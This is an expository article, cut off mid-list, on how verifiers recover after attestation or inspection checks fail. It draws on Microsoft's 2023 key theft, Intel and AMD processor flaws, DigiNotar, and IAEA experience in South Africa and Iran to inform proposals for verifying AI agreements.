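# Recovering after a verification break: patching, revocation, replacement and renegotiation

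## What a verification break is and what recovery involves

Agreements that limit what states or companies may do usually include some way to check compliance, such as inspectors who visit a site, seals on a container, or a chip that reports which software it is running. A verification break is an event after which evidence that used to show compliance no longer does. Recovery is the work of once again obtaining evidence that the checking party has good reason to believe. Engineers have often done this work in computer security, but it has been much rarer among diplomats in arms control. Proposals for checking an international agreement on AI borrow from both fields.

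A break at Microsoft shows what changes for the party doing the checking. Exchange Online, the company's hosted email service, admits users who present a token, a short digital pass that Microsoft's identity system signs with a secret key. In May and June 2023, a hacking group known as Storm-0558, which investigators link to China, forged tokens with a key Microsoft had created in 2016. The group read mail at 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce Departments, according to the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of officials and industry experts.

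After the theft, a valid signature showed only that whoever made the token had the key, not that Microsoft had issued it. Microsoft recognised the forgeries because they were signed with a key that was meant for consumer accounts and was no longer supposed to sign new tokens. It could not tell when the theft had happened, so older signatures were in doubt too. It drew up 46 hypotheses about how the thieves got the key and was still investigating them nine months later.

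AI chips have also had a verification break. In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech disclosed an attack called TEE.fail. SecurityWeek reported that it lets someone with physical access to a machine defeat the check that an AI workload is running under Nvidia's hardware protection. A criminal would find it hard to get physical access to somebody else's data centre, but a state that has promised other states not to misuse its own data centre already has that access.

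### Prover, verifier and evidence

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, borrow the terms "prover" and "verifier" from computer security. The prover is the party that tries to show, perhaps falsely, that it is complying, and the verifier is the party that checks. Between states, the prover would be a government answering for the companies on its territory, and the verifier would be another government or a third party such as an international inspectorate. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, point out that some agreements put each state in both roles at once. They also distinguish unilateral verification, such as satellite imagery, from cooperative verification, in which the prover takes an active part. Cooperative verification is more exposed to the kind of break described above because the evidence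 comes from the prover's own machines and buildings.

The IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a standards document from 2023, divides the verifier's job further. A "verifier" appraises the evidence, and a "relying party" decides what to do with the result. One organisation may do both, but where two share the job, the relying party can go on accepting a device that the verifier has flagged as unsafe.

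### From boot ROM to attestation

Anyone who controls a computer can alter its software to report whatever they like, so a remote check has to start from something they cannot alter. On most secure chips that is the boot ROM, the first code the chip runs, which the maker sets at manufacture and no update can change. The boot ROM loads the next piece of code, the firmware, only if it carries the maker's digital signature. The maker signs with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Firmware is the built-in software that runs a device beneath the operating system, and it checks the next piece of code in the same way.

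*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, by Gu, Valdez and colleagues, reconstructs this chain for Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. Nvidia has published little of the design, so the reconstruction relied partly on intercepting traffic between the chip and its driver software. A small security processor starts from its own boot ROM, then checks the signature on the first firmware for a second processor, which manages the rest of the chip. That firmware then checks the larger program that follows. Every later check assumes that the component at the start of the chain is correct, and engineers call this component the root of trust. If it is faulty, all the later checks can still pass without showing that the firmware is genuine.

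Ordinary processors also have a layer called microcode, low-level instructions that translate a program's commands into operations the hardware can perform. The processor loads its microcode at start-up, and a newer version can replace it later in the boot process, so the maker can change the behaviour of a processor it sold years ago. Microcode also matters for AI chips because Nvidia's protected mode works only alongside an ordinary processor with its own protections, and Gu and colleagues note that a compromise of that processor also undermines the AI chip's guarantees.

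Attestation, at the top of the chain, is a statement of what code the device is running, signed with a key held in the hardware. For each component it measures, the H100 computes a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the code changes. It puts the fingerprints into a report of 64 records and signs the report with a key derived from a secret that Nvidia fused into that particular chip. The verifier compares the fingerprints with Nvidia's reference values and fails the chip if even one doesn't match.

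The verifier still has to confirm that the signing key belongs to a real Nvidia chip and not to a program imitating one. It does this with a certificate, a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given holder. A certificate is only as trustworthy as its signer's credentials, which another certificate confirms in turn. On the H100, five certificates lead from the attestation key up to Nvidia's root certificate. The verifier uses its own copy of the root in case someone has tampered with the one supplied. It also checks with an online Nvidia service whether the company has revoked any certificate in the chain, meaning declared it invalid before its expiry date. This assumes that Nvidia has kept its own signing keys safe and that the fused secret has never left the chip.

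Treaty inspections rest on consent instead. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material into making them. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, each such state must negotiate and conclude an agreement with the agency, and the inspectors' powers come from that agreement (IAEA, 2022). An inspection right is therefore a state's advance permission, in a binding text, for outsiders to visit certain places and check certain things. Inspectors leave seals and cameras in place between visits, which work rather like attestation, but improving this equipment does not allow inspectors to enter a building that the agreement leaves out.

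### Three kinds of break

Some breaks come from a flaw in a mechanism, such as a boot ROM that accepts code it should reject or a processor that leaks data it should protect. The device then produces valid-looking evidence for a false claim. The remedy is to repair the mechanism or take it out of service. Issuing new keys does not help for long, because a flaw that exposed the old keys will expose the new ones.

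A leaked secret is a different problem. The signature scheme at Microsoft worked as designed, but the wrong people had the key. Installing new software does not remove a thief's copy. Someone with the authority has to declare the key invalid, and everyone who checks signatures has to act on that declaration.

The third kind is a gap in legal authority. The instruments work and the secrets are safe, but the verifier has no right to look where the violation is, as with the nuclear weapons programme that Iraq hid from the IAEA until 1991. The reports from the declared sites may all be accurate, but they do not establish that the state complies. Closing the gap requires new consent from the state concerned, so it cannot be done by engineering alone.

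Real incidents mix these kinds. The key stolen from Microsoft should have opened only consumer accounts, but a separate flaw in how the mail system validated tokens let it open government mailboxes, so Microsoft had to revoke the key and fix the code. A flaw can also cause a leak. Secret Network, a blockchain that promises private transactions, kept one master secret inside SGX, a protected area of the Intel processor in every participating machine. In 2022, SGX.Fail's *How Stuff Gets eXposed* used a processor flaw to extract that secret from a machine the researchers had bought themselves. An update repairs the processor but doesn't remove copies of the secret that somebody may already have made.

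### What a full recovery has to do

A full recovery has to close the hole so that nobody can use it to produce more false evidence. It also has to stop verifiers from accepting evidence that someone could have produced through it. Finally, it has to establish what happened while the check was broken.

Microsoft invalidated the stolen key on 24 June 2023, nine days after the State Department first noticed unusual activity. Credentials derived from the key remained in the caches of other systems, which Microsoft had cleared by 27 June. Microsoft only partly met the last requirement. It identified the 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, but the standard logs went back only 30 days, so the intrusion may have begun before 15 May, the earliest date Microsoft had published. The Cyber Safety Review Board also considers it unresolved whether the group took other keys.

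Secret Network fared worse. Its developers estimated that about 4% of the machines registered before they intervened were potentially vulnerable, not counting anyone who had deliberately hidden. SGX.Fail says nobody can know for certain whether an attacker had exploited the vulnerability first. The developers began working on a way to change the master secret, which would protect future transactions but not past ones.

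When a seal or camera shows an anomaly, the IAEA verifies the nuclear material itself to find out whether any is missing. This is re-verification, which means checking again the facts that the broken check was supposed to establish. It works because the uranium is still there to measure. A finished computation is harder to re-verify, because a chip that ran a forbidden training job in March may look no different in June from one that did not. Re-verification would therefore depend on records or traces that the break did not affect.

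### The exposure window

The exposure window is the time from the first possible exploitation of a break until verifiers no longer accept the evidence it affects. It is a sum of four terms, each starting where the one before it ends:

*exposure window = time undetected + time to devise a fix + time to deploy it + time until verifiers insist on it*

A verification break begins when exploitation becomes possible, which can be long before anyone is known to have tried it. In a hypothetical case, an agreement requires data centres to install a monitoring chip that attests which training jobs they run, and the chip's firmware has had a flaw since installation.

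| Term | What ends it | Days | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undetected | A researcher reports the flaw | 120 | 120 |
| Devising a fix | The maker releases new firmware | 30 | 150 |
| Deploying it | The data centres finish installing it | 60 | 210 |
| Insisting on it | The verifier rejects reports from old firmware | 30 | 240 |

The maker's release of a fix on day 150 ends only the second term, the time spent developing the fix, though headlines will probably call the problem solved. For another 90 days, a prover who wants to cheat can leave one cluster on the old firmware and send in reports that the verifier still accepts. If the maker's engineers had worked twice as fast, the window would have shrunk from 240 days to 225.

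The later terms also arise in real cases. *SoK*, by van Schaik, Seto and colleagues, found that across six well-known SGX flaws, motherboard makers had updates available for half their product lines about 52 days after a flaw became public. Owners often had to install the posted updates by hand, and the researchers suspect that many never did. The flaw that exposed Secret Network became public on 9 August 2022, but attestation began to enforce the update only 112 days later, on 29 November. That was the date of Intel's TCB recovery, the procedure that lets verifiers tell updated machines from old ones. Intel had originally planned to take until the following March.

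The last term may never end. PowerDVD, a program for playing Blu-ray discs, relied on SGX to guard the discs' decryption keys. Intel's attestation service marked unpatched machines as out of date, but PowerDVD's maker accepted them anyway because it could not expect film viewers to update their motherboards.

A verifier can also shorten the window by refusing the suspect evidence before a fix is in place. Secret Network did this on 4 October 2022, when it blocked all new machines, including sound ones. It began readmitting unaffected models about a month later. In the invented case, a verifier that rejected every report from day 120 would halve the window, but it would have no evidence from honest data centres until they had installed the new firmware. This trade-off is awkward for an arms-control verifier, because a prover might cheat while no evidence is being accepted.

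### Four recovery paths

Patching means that the maker issues corrected microcode, firmware or software and the prover installs it. Replacement means swapping the faulty hardware for sound hardware, the remaining option when the fault is in a boot ROM or the silicon. Baker and colleagues, who set out six layers of verification for AI, warn that insecure AI chips may need replacement. Revocation means that the party vouching for a key or certificate declares it invalid, and verifiers stop accepting anything that depends on it. Renegotiation means that the parties change the agreement to give the verifier the access or information it lacked. In the exposure window, bargaining then replaces devising a fix, and deployment is the time each state needs to bring the new text into force.

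## Finding what failed and what evidence can still be believed

Choosing a remedy requires finding out what broke. The investigation may take months or never finish, and in the meantime the verifier has to decide which reports to keep accepting. Five questions, taken in order, narrow the choice of remedy. They assume that the verifier had the legal right to look in the right place. If it did not, the parties have to renegotiate, even if the equipment is sound.

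1. Did a secret leak, or did only a code path fail? A code path is one route through a program, such as the routine that checks a signature. If the routine misbehaved but no key was within its reach, a patch is enough and the existing keys stay good. If a key was within reach, the verifier has to treat it as stolen. Some repairs deal with both problems. On Intel processors with SGX, as Palacios, Ault and colleagues (2022), in *AGAPECert*, point out, a microcode update raises a security version number and also gives the processor new attestation keys.

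2. Does the flaw lie below the layer that reports on it? Sound firmware can report accurately on a faulty application above it, so the verifier can ask each device whether it has the patched version. A fault in the firmware spoils that method. Firmware takes part in measuring itself, and Baker and colleagues warn that a malicious version might hide its own properties. The verifier then needs evidence from outside the chip's own reports. They suggest taking sample chips apart layer by layer and scanning the memory that holds the firmware, ideally only the part that runs first. This destroys the sample, and a modern chip can have up to 100 layers, although laboratories could work on many copies in parallel at extra cost.

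3. Does using the flaw need physical access? If it works over a network, every connected machine is in doubt at once, and outsiders may have used it as well as the prover. If an attacker has to open the server, as with TEE.fail, the prover's own locks and guards are no remedy under a treaty. The verifier would need its own cameras and tamper-evident enclosures around the servers, or else a different chip.

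4. How many devices share it? Each H100 has its own fused secret, so a verifier that learns of one extracted secret can revoke that chip's certificate and go on trusting the others. A design flaw affects every chip of the model. In a data centre with 100,000 identical chips, revoking one certificate costs the verifier a hundred-thousandth of its evidence, while rejecting the model costs it everything. The number also determines whether replacement is realistic.

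5. From what date could somebody have used it? The exposure window usually opens on the day the faulty version went into service. For a fault in the silicon, it is the day the chip left the factory, so nothing the chip has ever attested is safe. If the fault arrived with a firmware update, reports from before the update may survive. The date makes little difference to the repair, but it determines how much of the past the verifier has to check again.

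The verifier will have to act before it has all the answers. If it does not know whether a key leaked, it can revoke the key anyway, since a needless revocation only requires issuing new certificates, while a stolen key that stays valid lets the cheating continue. The decision is harder for hardware, because rejecting sound chips could idle an honest state's data centres until replacements arrive.

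### Remedies for each layer

In an appendix to their report, Baker and colleagues list ways to check each layer of a computing system and ways to deal with a flaw in it. The hypervisor in the top row is a program that keeps several operating systems apart on one machine. The application is the verifier's software, not the prover's.

| Layer | How to check that it is genuine | What to do about a vulnerability |
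|---|---|---|
| Application, operating system, hypervisor | Secure boot, in which each stage checks the next; a secure compiler | Patch the software or firmware, or revoke keys where applicable |
| Firmware | Methods from the rows above and below | Remedies from the row above or the row below |
| Hardware | Take apart and scan a random sample, oversee manufacturing, or both | Use verification methods that do not rely on the hardware, stop using the vulnerable chips, or revoke keys where applicable |

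Firmware has no remedies of its own because it shares those of software and hardware. Most firmware can be updated like software, but the boot ROM cannot, so a flaw there leaves only the remedies in the hardware row, which do not include patching.

The appendix marks verification without the hardware as technically ambitious. Of the six layers of verification that Baker and colleagues describe, only one relies on security features inside the AI chip. Two use separate devices, either taps on the network between chips or sensors for quantities such as power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. A verifier could start interviews with little preparation, but they are less useful if staff can lie convincingly. The taps and sensors still need research, and a verifier that starts installing them only after a chip has failed will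 wait a long time before it can use them.

Revocation also does less for hardware than its place in the table suggests. A chip whose keys the verifier has revoked can no longer produce acceptable evidence, but it can still train a model. A promise to stop using vulnerable chips doesn't prevent that either, so somebody has to check it by sealing the machines, cutting their power or taking them away.

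A verifier may not be able to trust a patch, because the company that designs a chip usually has the authority to sign its firmware updates, and under an AI agreement that company may answer to the prover's government. Baker and colleagues want a secure way to revoke signing keys so that the designer cannot abuse this authority. The verifier would also have to examine the patch as carefully as it examined the original.

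### Checking the past again

None of these remedies covers the past. Re-verification does, but it needs trustworthy records or something physical to measure.

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority, a company whose signature web browsers accepted as proof that a site was genuine. An intruder entered its network in June 2011 and in July began issuing certificates in other organisations' names. DigiNotar noticed on 19 July and revoked the false certificates it could find, but it missed at least one, for Google's domains. Somebody used that certificate to intercept Iranian users' traffic. It came to light in late August, when a Gmail user in Iran reported a browser warning.

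Fox-IT, the security company that investigated, identified 531 false certificates. It also found serial numbers on DigiNotar's systems that it could not match to any certificate, so there may have been more. DigiNotar had kept its logs on the same servers that the intruder controlled, and the intruder had tampered with them. A certificate authority normally revokes certificates by publishing a list of the bad ones, but nobody could complete that list here. DigiNotar first changed its online service to report every certificate as revoked unless it was on a list of known good ones. Browser makers then stopped trusting the company altogether, which also invalidated genuine certificates, including many belonging to the Dutch government. DigiNotar was bankrupt before the end of September.

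South Africa had better records, and the uranium still existed. The country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, and its comprehensive safeguards agreement, which put all its nuclear material under IAEA checks, came into force that September. No check had broken at its main enrichment plant, because the IAEA had never inspected it, but inspectors faced the same task as after a break. They had to judge whether the declared stock of uranium was complete after years without outside monitoring. In March 1993, President F. W. de Klerk disclosed that the country had built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before joining the treaty.

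The inspectors worked backwards from the plant's operating records. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, by splitting natural uranium into an enriched product and a depleted waste. Since the process neither creates nor destroys uranium-235, the amount going in has to match the amount coming out, which gives

*P = F × (f − w) / (p − w)*

where *P* is the mass of product, *F* the mass of uranium fed in, and *f*, *p* and *w* the shares of uranium-235 in the feed, the product and the waste. Suppose a plant took in 100 tonnes of natural uranium (0.711% uranium-235) and made product at 90%, leaving waste at 0.30%. It should have produced about 458 kg. If the waste was really at 0.35%, the figure falls to about 403 kg. An error of a twentieth of a percentage point in the waste therefore hides or invents some 55 kg of weapons-grade uranium, about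 two bombs' worth by the IAEA's usual reckoning.

These figures are invented, but the inspectors met the same difficulty. Their early calculations left an apparent discrepancy, and they had to examine the plant's history and waste more closely to reduce it. They also interviewed former staff and visited sites that the agreement alone did not entitle them to enter. In September 1993, the IAEA reported that it had found no indication that the declared inventory was incomplete or that any of the weapons programme survived. This finding was weaker than proof, and it took two years to reach with a government that wanted the inspectors to succeed.

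Baker and colleagues propose a similar balance for AI, called compute accounting. The verifier works out how much computation the known chips could have done over a period, and the prover has to account for all of it with declared jobs. A false figure for a chip's speed would distort the result much as a wrong waste figure does. The balance also fails if the prover has chips the verifier hasn't counted, and the IAEA has had a similar problem in Iran.

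### Iran's lost continuity of knowledge

Between visits, the IAEA uses cameras, seals and monitors to keep an unbroken record that nothing has changed since the last measurement. The agency calls this continuity of knowledge. Much of its monitoring equipment in Iran was there under the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), a 2015 agreement between Iran and six world powers. On 23 February 2021, Iran stopped carrying out its commitments under the JCPOA and under the Additional Protocol, which had given inspectors wider access.

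The loss looked recoverable at first because Iran let the cameras keep recording, with the data under IAEA seal inside the country, so that inspectors could fill the gap if Iran returned to the agreement. But in June 2021 an incident at Karaj, a workshop making parts for uranium-enriching centrifuges, destroyed some of the equipment and data. Replacement cameras were not installed until that December, and the IAEA acknowledges in an account republished by Iran Watch that Iran may have made parts there in the meantime. In June 2022, at Iran's request, the agency removed 27 cameras and two other monitoring systems.

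The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022) set out what re-verification would require. Iran would have to hand over all its records for the period without monitoring, and inspectors would have to check them for consistency. The agency would also need additional inspection measures and would have to establish whether the sealed recordings were complete and accurate. Even if all this went well, the agency expected "considerable challenges" in reconciling Iran's declared centrifuges and heavy water, a material used in some reactors, with the situation before February 2021. In a later report, the IAEA (2022) added that any new baseline would take considerable time to establish.

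By September 2025 the IAEA had concluded that it would not be able to restore continuity of knowledge about Iran's production and stock of centrifuges and their main parts, heavy water, or uranium ore concentrate (*Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran*, 2025).

The International Atomic Energy Agency had also lost track of Iran's enriched uranium, for a different reason. On 13 June 2025, Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites, and the United States later joined. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and in July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with it. In Cairo that September, the two sides agreed on procedures for resuming inspections, but Iran declared the agreement terminated on 20 November.

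The agency does have a baseline for the uranium. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 2026) puts the total enriched stockpile at 9,874.9 kg on the day the bombing began. Of this, 440.9 kg was enriched to as much as 60%, close to weapons grade, and inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of that portion. The agency could give no information on the stockpile's size, composition or whereabouts since the bombing began. The only site it had been able to inspect was the Bushehr nuclear power plant.

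In November 2026 Iran told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not proceed under the threat of further attack, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Inspectors still had not checked Iran's highly enriched material after 17 months, though the agency's guidelines call for monthly checks. They had also never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025, because the bombing began on the day the first inspection was due. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material.

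The IAEA describes its loss of knowledge about Iran's uranium as something to fix urgently, and its loss of knowledge about centrifuges as permanent. This is probably because inspectors who regain access can weigh and analyse the uranium and compare it with the figures for June 2025. A shortfall could mean that some was diverted, or only that some is under rubble. Inspectors can count the centrifuges Iran shows them, but they have no reliable figure for how many it made while nobody was watching. AI chips are more like centrifuges in this respect. If monitoring of a chip factory lapsed for a year, a later inspection of the declared data centres would not reveal how many chips had gone elsewhere.

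### Evidence with an independent date

A verifier can avoid some re-verification by arranging in advance for old evidence to stay credible after a break. Otherwise, revoking a device's attestation key puts everything the device ever signed in doubt, because anyone holding a stolen key can sign a new statement and backdate it.

An independent timestamp prevents this backdating. Palacios and colleagues designed a system for businesses that have to prove something to a regulator without handing over private data. In one example, a fishing crew must show that it stayed in permitted waters but treats its fishing grounds as a trade secret. The crew and the regulator agree on a program, which runs inside SGX on the crew's computer, reads the catch locations and outputs a yes or a no. The processor attests that it ran the agreed program. When timing matters, the system can also put a hash of that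 attestation on a blockchain, a shared record that no single participant can rewrite. The hash reveals nothing about the data, but it shows that the attestation existed by the time the hash was recorded.

If the processor's key later turns out to be compromised, the regulator recomputes the hash and looks up when it entered the record. The attestation can still be believed if that date is before the earliest date on which anybody could have exploited the flaw. Otherwise, the timestamp shows only that the statement existed by then, and it may be a forgery.

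*b* is hard to determine. Palacios and colleagues suggest that a regulator might treat an attestation as likely to be valid if its hash was on the blockchain before the vulnerability was discovered. But discovery here means the day the public or the verifier found out, and somebody else may have known for years. In the earlier invented example, a researcher reported the monitoring chip's flaw on day 120. The flaw had been there since installation, so *b* is day 0 and a timestamp can't show that any report is reliable. If a firmware update had introduced the flaw on day 80, reports timestamped before then could still be believed. In that case, a verifier that used the discovery date would wrongly keep 40 days of suspect evidence.

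Palacios and colleagues are not very worried about this risk, because a dishonest business would find it far easier to falsify its data than to extract a key from a processor. That is reasonable for fishing crews, who also face audits and prosecution. The argument is weaker for a government with its own chip laboratories and intelligence services, which may find a flaw long before independent researchers do and has strong reason to keep it secret.

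The date also has to be recorded outside the prover's control. DigiNotar's logs were dated, but the intruder could edit them. Browser makers later began requiring certificates to appear in public logs monitored by outside parties, so a certificate authority's own records are no longer the only ones. An AI agreement could similarly require the hash of each attestation to be sent to the verifier, or to several states at once, on the day the device makes it. A hash is a few dozen bytes long and discloses nothing about the model, so secrecy is a weak reason to refuse.

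When an attestation falls on the wrong side of *b*, its timestamp can still help with re-verification. In the fishing system, the attestation also covers a hash of the input data, so an auditor can demand the data, confirm that nobody has changed it since that date, and run the program again under supervision. Training a large AI model a second time would cost too much, but Baker and colleagues describe re-running randomly chosen parts of a declared job and comparing the results with the saved intermediate versions of the model. This check can show that the declared job took place, but it cannot rule out another job on the same chips unless compute accounting shows there was no time for one. It also works only if the prover has kept the code, the data and the intermediate versions.

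## Patching microcode, firmware and software libraries

Patching is usually the cheapest repair because the chips can stay in place. Intel's process, called trusted computing base (TCB) recovery, patches machines and lets verifiers distinguish them from unpatched ones. Intel has done this often enough to show how long each stage takes.

### How TCB recovery works

Intel's server processors have two protected modes that rely on attestation. SGX, which held Secret Network's master secret, protects an enclave, a sealed-off part of one program. Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) protects a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others. Both modes depend on components that Intel can update: the microcode, some signed modules that run at start-up and, for TDX, a module that manages the protected virtual machines. Together, the versions of these components make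 up the TCB level.

A recovery raises that level. Most of its steps appear in Intel's *Infrastructure Setup*, a guide for data-centre operators:

1. Intel publishes a corrected component with a higher security version number.
2. The operator installs it and, for some fixes, restarts the machine.
3. The processor derives a new attestation key from its fused secret and the new version number. A machine still running the old version cannot derive this key.
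4. The operator fetches a certificate for the new key from Intel. If the fix changed part of the BIOS, the firmware that starts the main processor, the operator first has to register the machine with Intel again.
5. Intel publishes new reference data, a signed list of the TCB levels it recognises for each type of processor. Verifiers download the list and have to refresh their copies at least every 30 days.
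6. The verifier compares each attestation with the list and rejects machines on an old level.

The verifier can skip the last step. An unpatched machine keeps working and signing with its old key, and its signatures are still valid. The new reference data only changes the machine's status to "OutOfDate", and the verifier decides how to respond.

A recovery also replaces keys that the flaw may have leaked. Website owners had to do this separately after Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library. A recovery cannot help if the flaw exposed the fused secret itself, because an attacker could then derive the later keys too.

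### Which fixes need a restart

Some updates load into a running machine, while others have to wait for a restart. Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation*, the company's main page on recoveries, labels each combination of flaw and processor with the kind of update it needs. The main kinds are these:

| Component | How the operator installs the fix | What has to happen before attestation shows it |
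|---|---|---|
| Intel's own SGX enclaves | Update and reload them | No restart |
| TDX module | Load it at run time, if the hypervisor can keep the virtual machines alive | Otherwise a warm restart |
| Microcode that the operating system can load | Load it at run time | For SGX, close every enclave and reopen it; a warm restart if the operating system or hypervisor lacks the necessary support |
| Microcode that has to come with the BIOS | Install a new BIOS | A restart |
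| Signed start-up module in the BIOS | Install a new BIOS | A cold restart, with the power fully off |

The last column covers evidence of a fix, which can appear after the fix takes effect. One type of start-up module takes effect while the machine is running, but attestation does not reflect it until after a cold restart. Until then, an honest operator who has fixed the vulnerability can still appear unpatched.

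The kind of fix also determines whom the operator has to wait for. For recovery 20, Intel told operators of TDX machines to get a new BIOS from the machine's manufacturer. Recovery 21 needed only a new TDX module, which an operator with a suitable hypervisor could load without stopping any virtual machines. Intel's page also has a label for flaws that the company does not plan to fix, and some hardware flaws cannot be fixed by any update.

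### Recoveries 17 to 21

Intel aims for two recoveries a year and has roughly kept to that. It publishes the new reference data on the day it discloses the flaws, but only verifiers that request "early" data receive it then. Other verifiers get it on a later, "standard" date.

| Recovery | Disclosure and early data | Default data |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | February 2024 | About September 2024 |
| 18 | September and November 2024 | November 2025 |
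| 19 | 13 May 2025 | 13 May 2026 |
| 20 | 12 August 2025 | 12 August 2026 |
| 21 (TDX only) | 10 February 2026 | 10 February 2027 |

The first two default dates follow from *Act now* (Beekman, 2025), which dates the first recovery of 2024 to 12 March, slightly later than the date in Intel's label for it. Beekman works for Fortanix, which sells attestation services. Older reference data used to stay valid for at most six weeks after a new version appeared. Intel extended this to six months for the March 2024 recovery and to twelve months for the one in November.

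A verifier that keeps the default setting will therefore treat a TDX machine without the recovery 21 fixes as up to date until 10 February 2027, a year after Intel disclosed the flaws. Since copies of the data last 30 days, a verifier that refreshed its copy on 9 February could keep accepting the machine until 11 March. Because the delays overlap, the default data still described recovery 18 between 10 February and 13 May 2026, so a machine could pass without the fixes from three recoveries.

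With early data, the same machine was out of date from the first day, and so was every honest machine whose operator had learned of the flaws that morning.

Early data can also be wrong. In recovery 19, it required a new BIOS for some processors when microcode loaded by the operating system should have been enough. In *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update*, Scott_R_Intel, a moderator on Intel's forum, attributed the error to an "implementation oversight" in mid-May 2025 and announced a correction for three processor families on 8 August, with others to follow. For about twelve weeks, operators who had done everything necessary could fail the check, though the error did not affect verifiers on the default setting.

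For a while, the long overlap also let provers conceal that they had not installed updates. Every version of the reference data carried a valid Intel signature, so a verifier that relied on the signature alone could not tell which version was newest. As Beekman explains, an operator could present an old version and put off its updates for a year without the customer noticing. Fortanix raised the problem in September 2024, and in April 2025 Intel began publishing signed numbers that identify the versions. These numbers protect only verifiers that check them. A treaty verifier should fetch the data itself rather than accept a copy from the prover. It would still depend on Intel's judgement of which level is current, unless the agreement required several parties to approve updates.

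On 11 August 2026, Intel (2026) released microcode for a flaw in its Xeon 6 processors that could leak data, and said that another TCB recovery "is planned", without giving a date. On the same day, Intel (2026) disclosed three more flaws in the TDX module, rated high severity overall. On fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors, they affect module versions up to 1.5.28, but recovery 21 requires only version 1.5.24. Until the next recovery's reference data appears, even a verifier that uses early data will accept machines with publicly known flaws, unless it also checks the module version.

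### AMD's faulty signature check

TCB recovery depends on a processor accepting microcode only from its maker. In September 2024, researchers at Google told AMD that its processors could accept microcode from others, Security Affairs reported.

The flaw, CVE-2024-56161, was in the read-only code that checks the signature on a microcode update. According to The Hacker News (2025), Google's notice traced it to an insecure hash function. A maker signs only the hash of an update, so if the hash function is weak, a malicious update may match a valid signature. Someone with administrator rights on a server could then load malicious microcode and defeat SEV-SNP, AMD's counterpart to TDX. Under an AI agreement, the prover would have administrator rights on all its own servers. AI chips would be affected too, since Nvidia's protected mode depends on the ordinary processor beside it.

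AMD could not rewrite the read-only code, so, according to its notice, it issued new microcode that stops the processor from accepting malicious updates. Some models also needed new firmware for SEV, the part of the system that produces the attestation report. The operator then had to install a new BIOS and restart the machine. After that, the report would show that the fix was in place, and customers could check this from inside their own virtual machines. The restart was probably unavoidable, because a processor already running malicious microcode could misreport its own version.

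The repair made later patches less convenient to install. On some models, operators can no longer load microcode into a running machine. On others, they can do so only if the BIOS is recent enough, and trying it with an older BIOS causes a fault.

AMD sent the first fixes to server manufacturers on 13 December 2024, about three months after Google's report, and published its notice on 3 February 2025. Google released a test demonstrating the flaw but held back further details and tools until 5 March (Culafi, 2025, *AMD, Google disclose Zen processor microcode vulnerability*). The delay gave operators a month to install the fix. It helped owners of the newest generation, Zen 5, less because AMD added that generation to its list of affected products only on 7 April, with the fix for its main server line due the same month.

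Manufacturers therefore had fixes 52 days before the public heard of the flaw. This is normal practice and usually sensible, because it lets them prepare updates before attackers know a flaw exists. Under a treaty it would be awkward, because if a chip maker handled a flaw in monitoring chips this way, server manufacturers in the prover's country might learn of it weeks before the verifier did.

### How long software fixes take to arrive

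Software fixes often pass through several organisations too. Android's core, its kernel, comes from Linux. A fix goes first into Linux, then into the monthly branches of the Android kernel that Google prepares for phone makers, and finally into the firmware that phone owners install. *Aftershock* (Shehada and Qian, 2026) traced the fixes for 17 flaws along this route.

The fixes took a median of 21.5 days to reach the monthly branches, across 201 combinations of flaw and branch. They took a median of 181 days to reach Google's own Pixel phones, but that figure comes from only eight combinations of flaw and phone model. The slowest stage was therefore the last, from finished kernel to phone, even though Google controls both ends.

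Both medians exclude fixes that had not yet arrived. Another nine Pixel combinations were still unpatched in the latest firmware that Shehada and Qian examined, after a median wait of at least 154 days. Including the unpatched branches whose delay they could measure raises the median for branches from 21.5 days to at least 71.4.

A device can also receive regular updates and still miss a particular fix. One fix was available in a kernel branch on 1 July 2026, but by 15 September the Pixel 10 had gone through three firmware releases and two kernel updates without receiving it, because the phone was following an older branch. A verifier that checks only when a machine was last updated could wrongly conclude that it has a fix, so attestation has to identify the exact version.

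### PHP's emergency release

PHP's maintainers moved much faster in October 2026, though only at the very end. PHP is the programming language behind about 70% of websites. Two flaws in it, together known as PHP2Shell, let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in.

Two flaws had been in PHP for more than a decade. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, recounts that researchers found several worrying bugs in 2024, but the maintainers left them alone because nobody could exploit them. According to Constantin (2026), in *A structural failure*, the PHP Foundation, which supports the language's development, said it found one of the two flaws that year and then stalled for months over a fix. Earlier in 2026, a team at the security firm Calif built working attacks with help from AI and reported them to the foundation.

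The maintainers planned to publish the flaws and the fixes together at 14:00 GMT on 21 October. Until then, those who knew were supposed to keep quiet, an arrangement known as an embargo. It began to fail before the deadline:

- On 17 October, Amazon's decoy servers recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws, as Tsai (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, noted from the company's report.
- On 20 October, a user of the forum Hacker News posted the flaws' identifiers and the range of PHP versions affected. Poireault (2026), in *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*, notes that the post overstated their severity and gave the wrong release date.
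- Chainguard, a software supplier, shipped fixes to its customers early. The PHP Foundation accused it of breaking the embargo, as Gooding (2026), in *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches*, reported.

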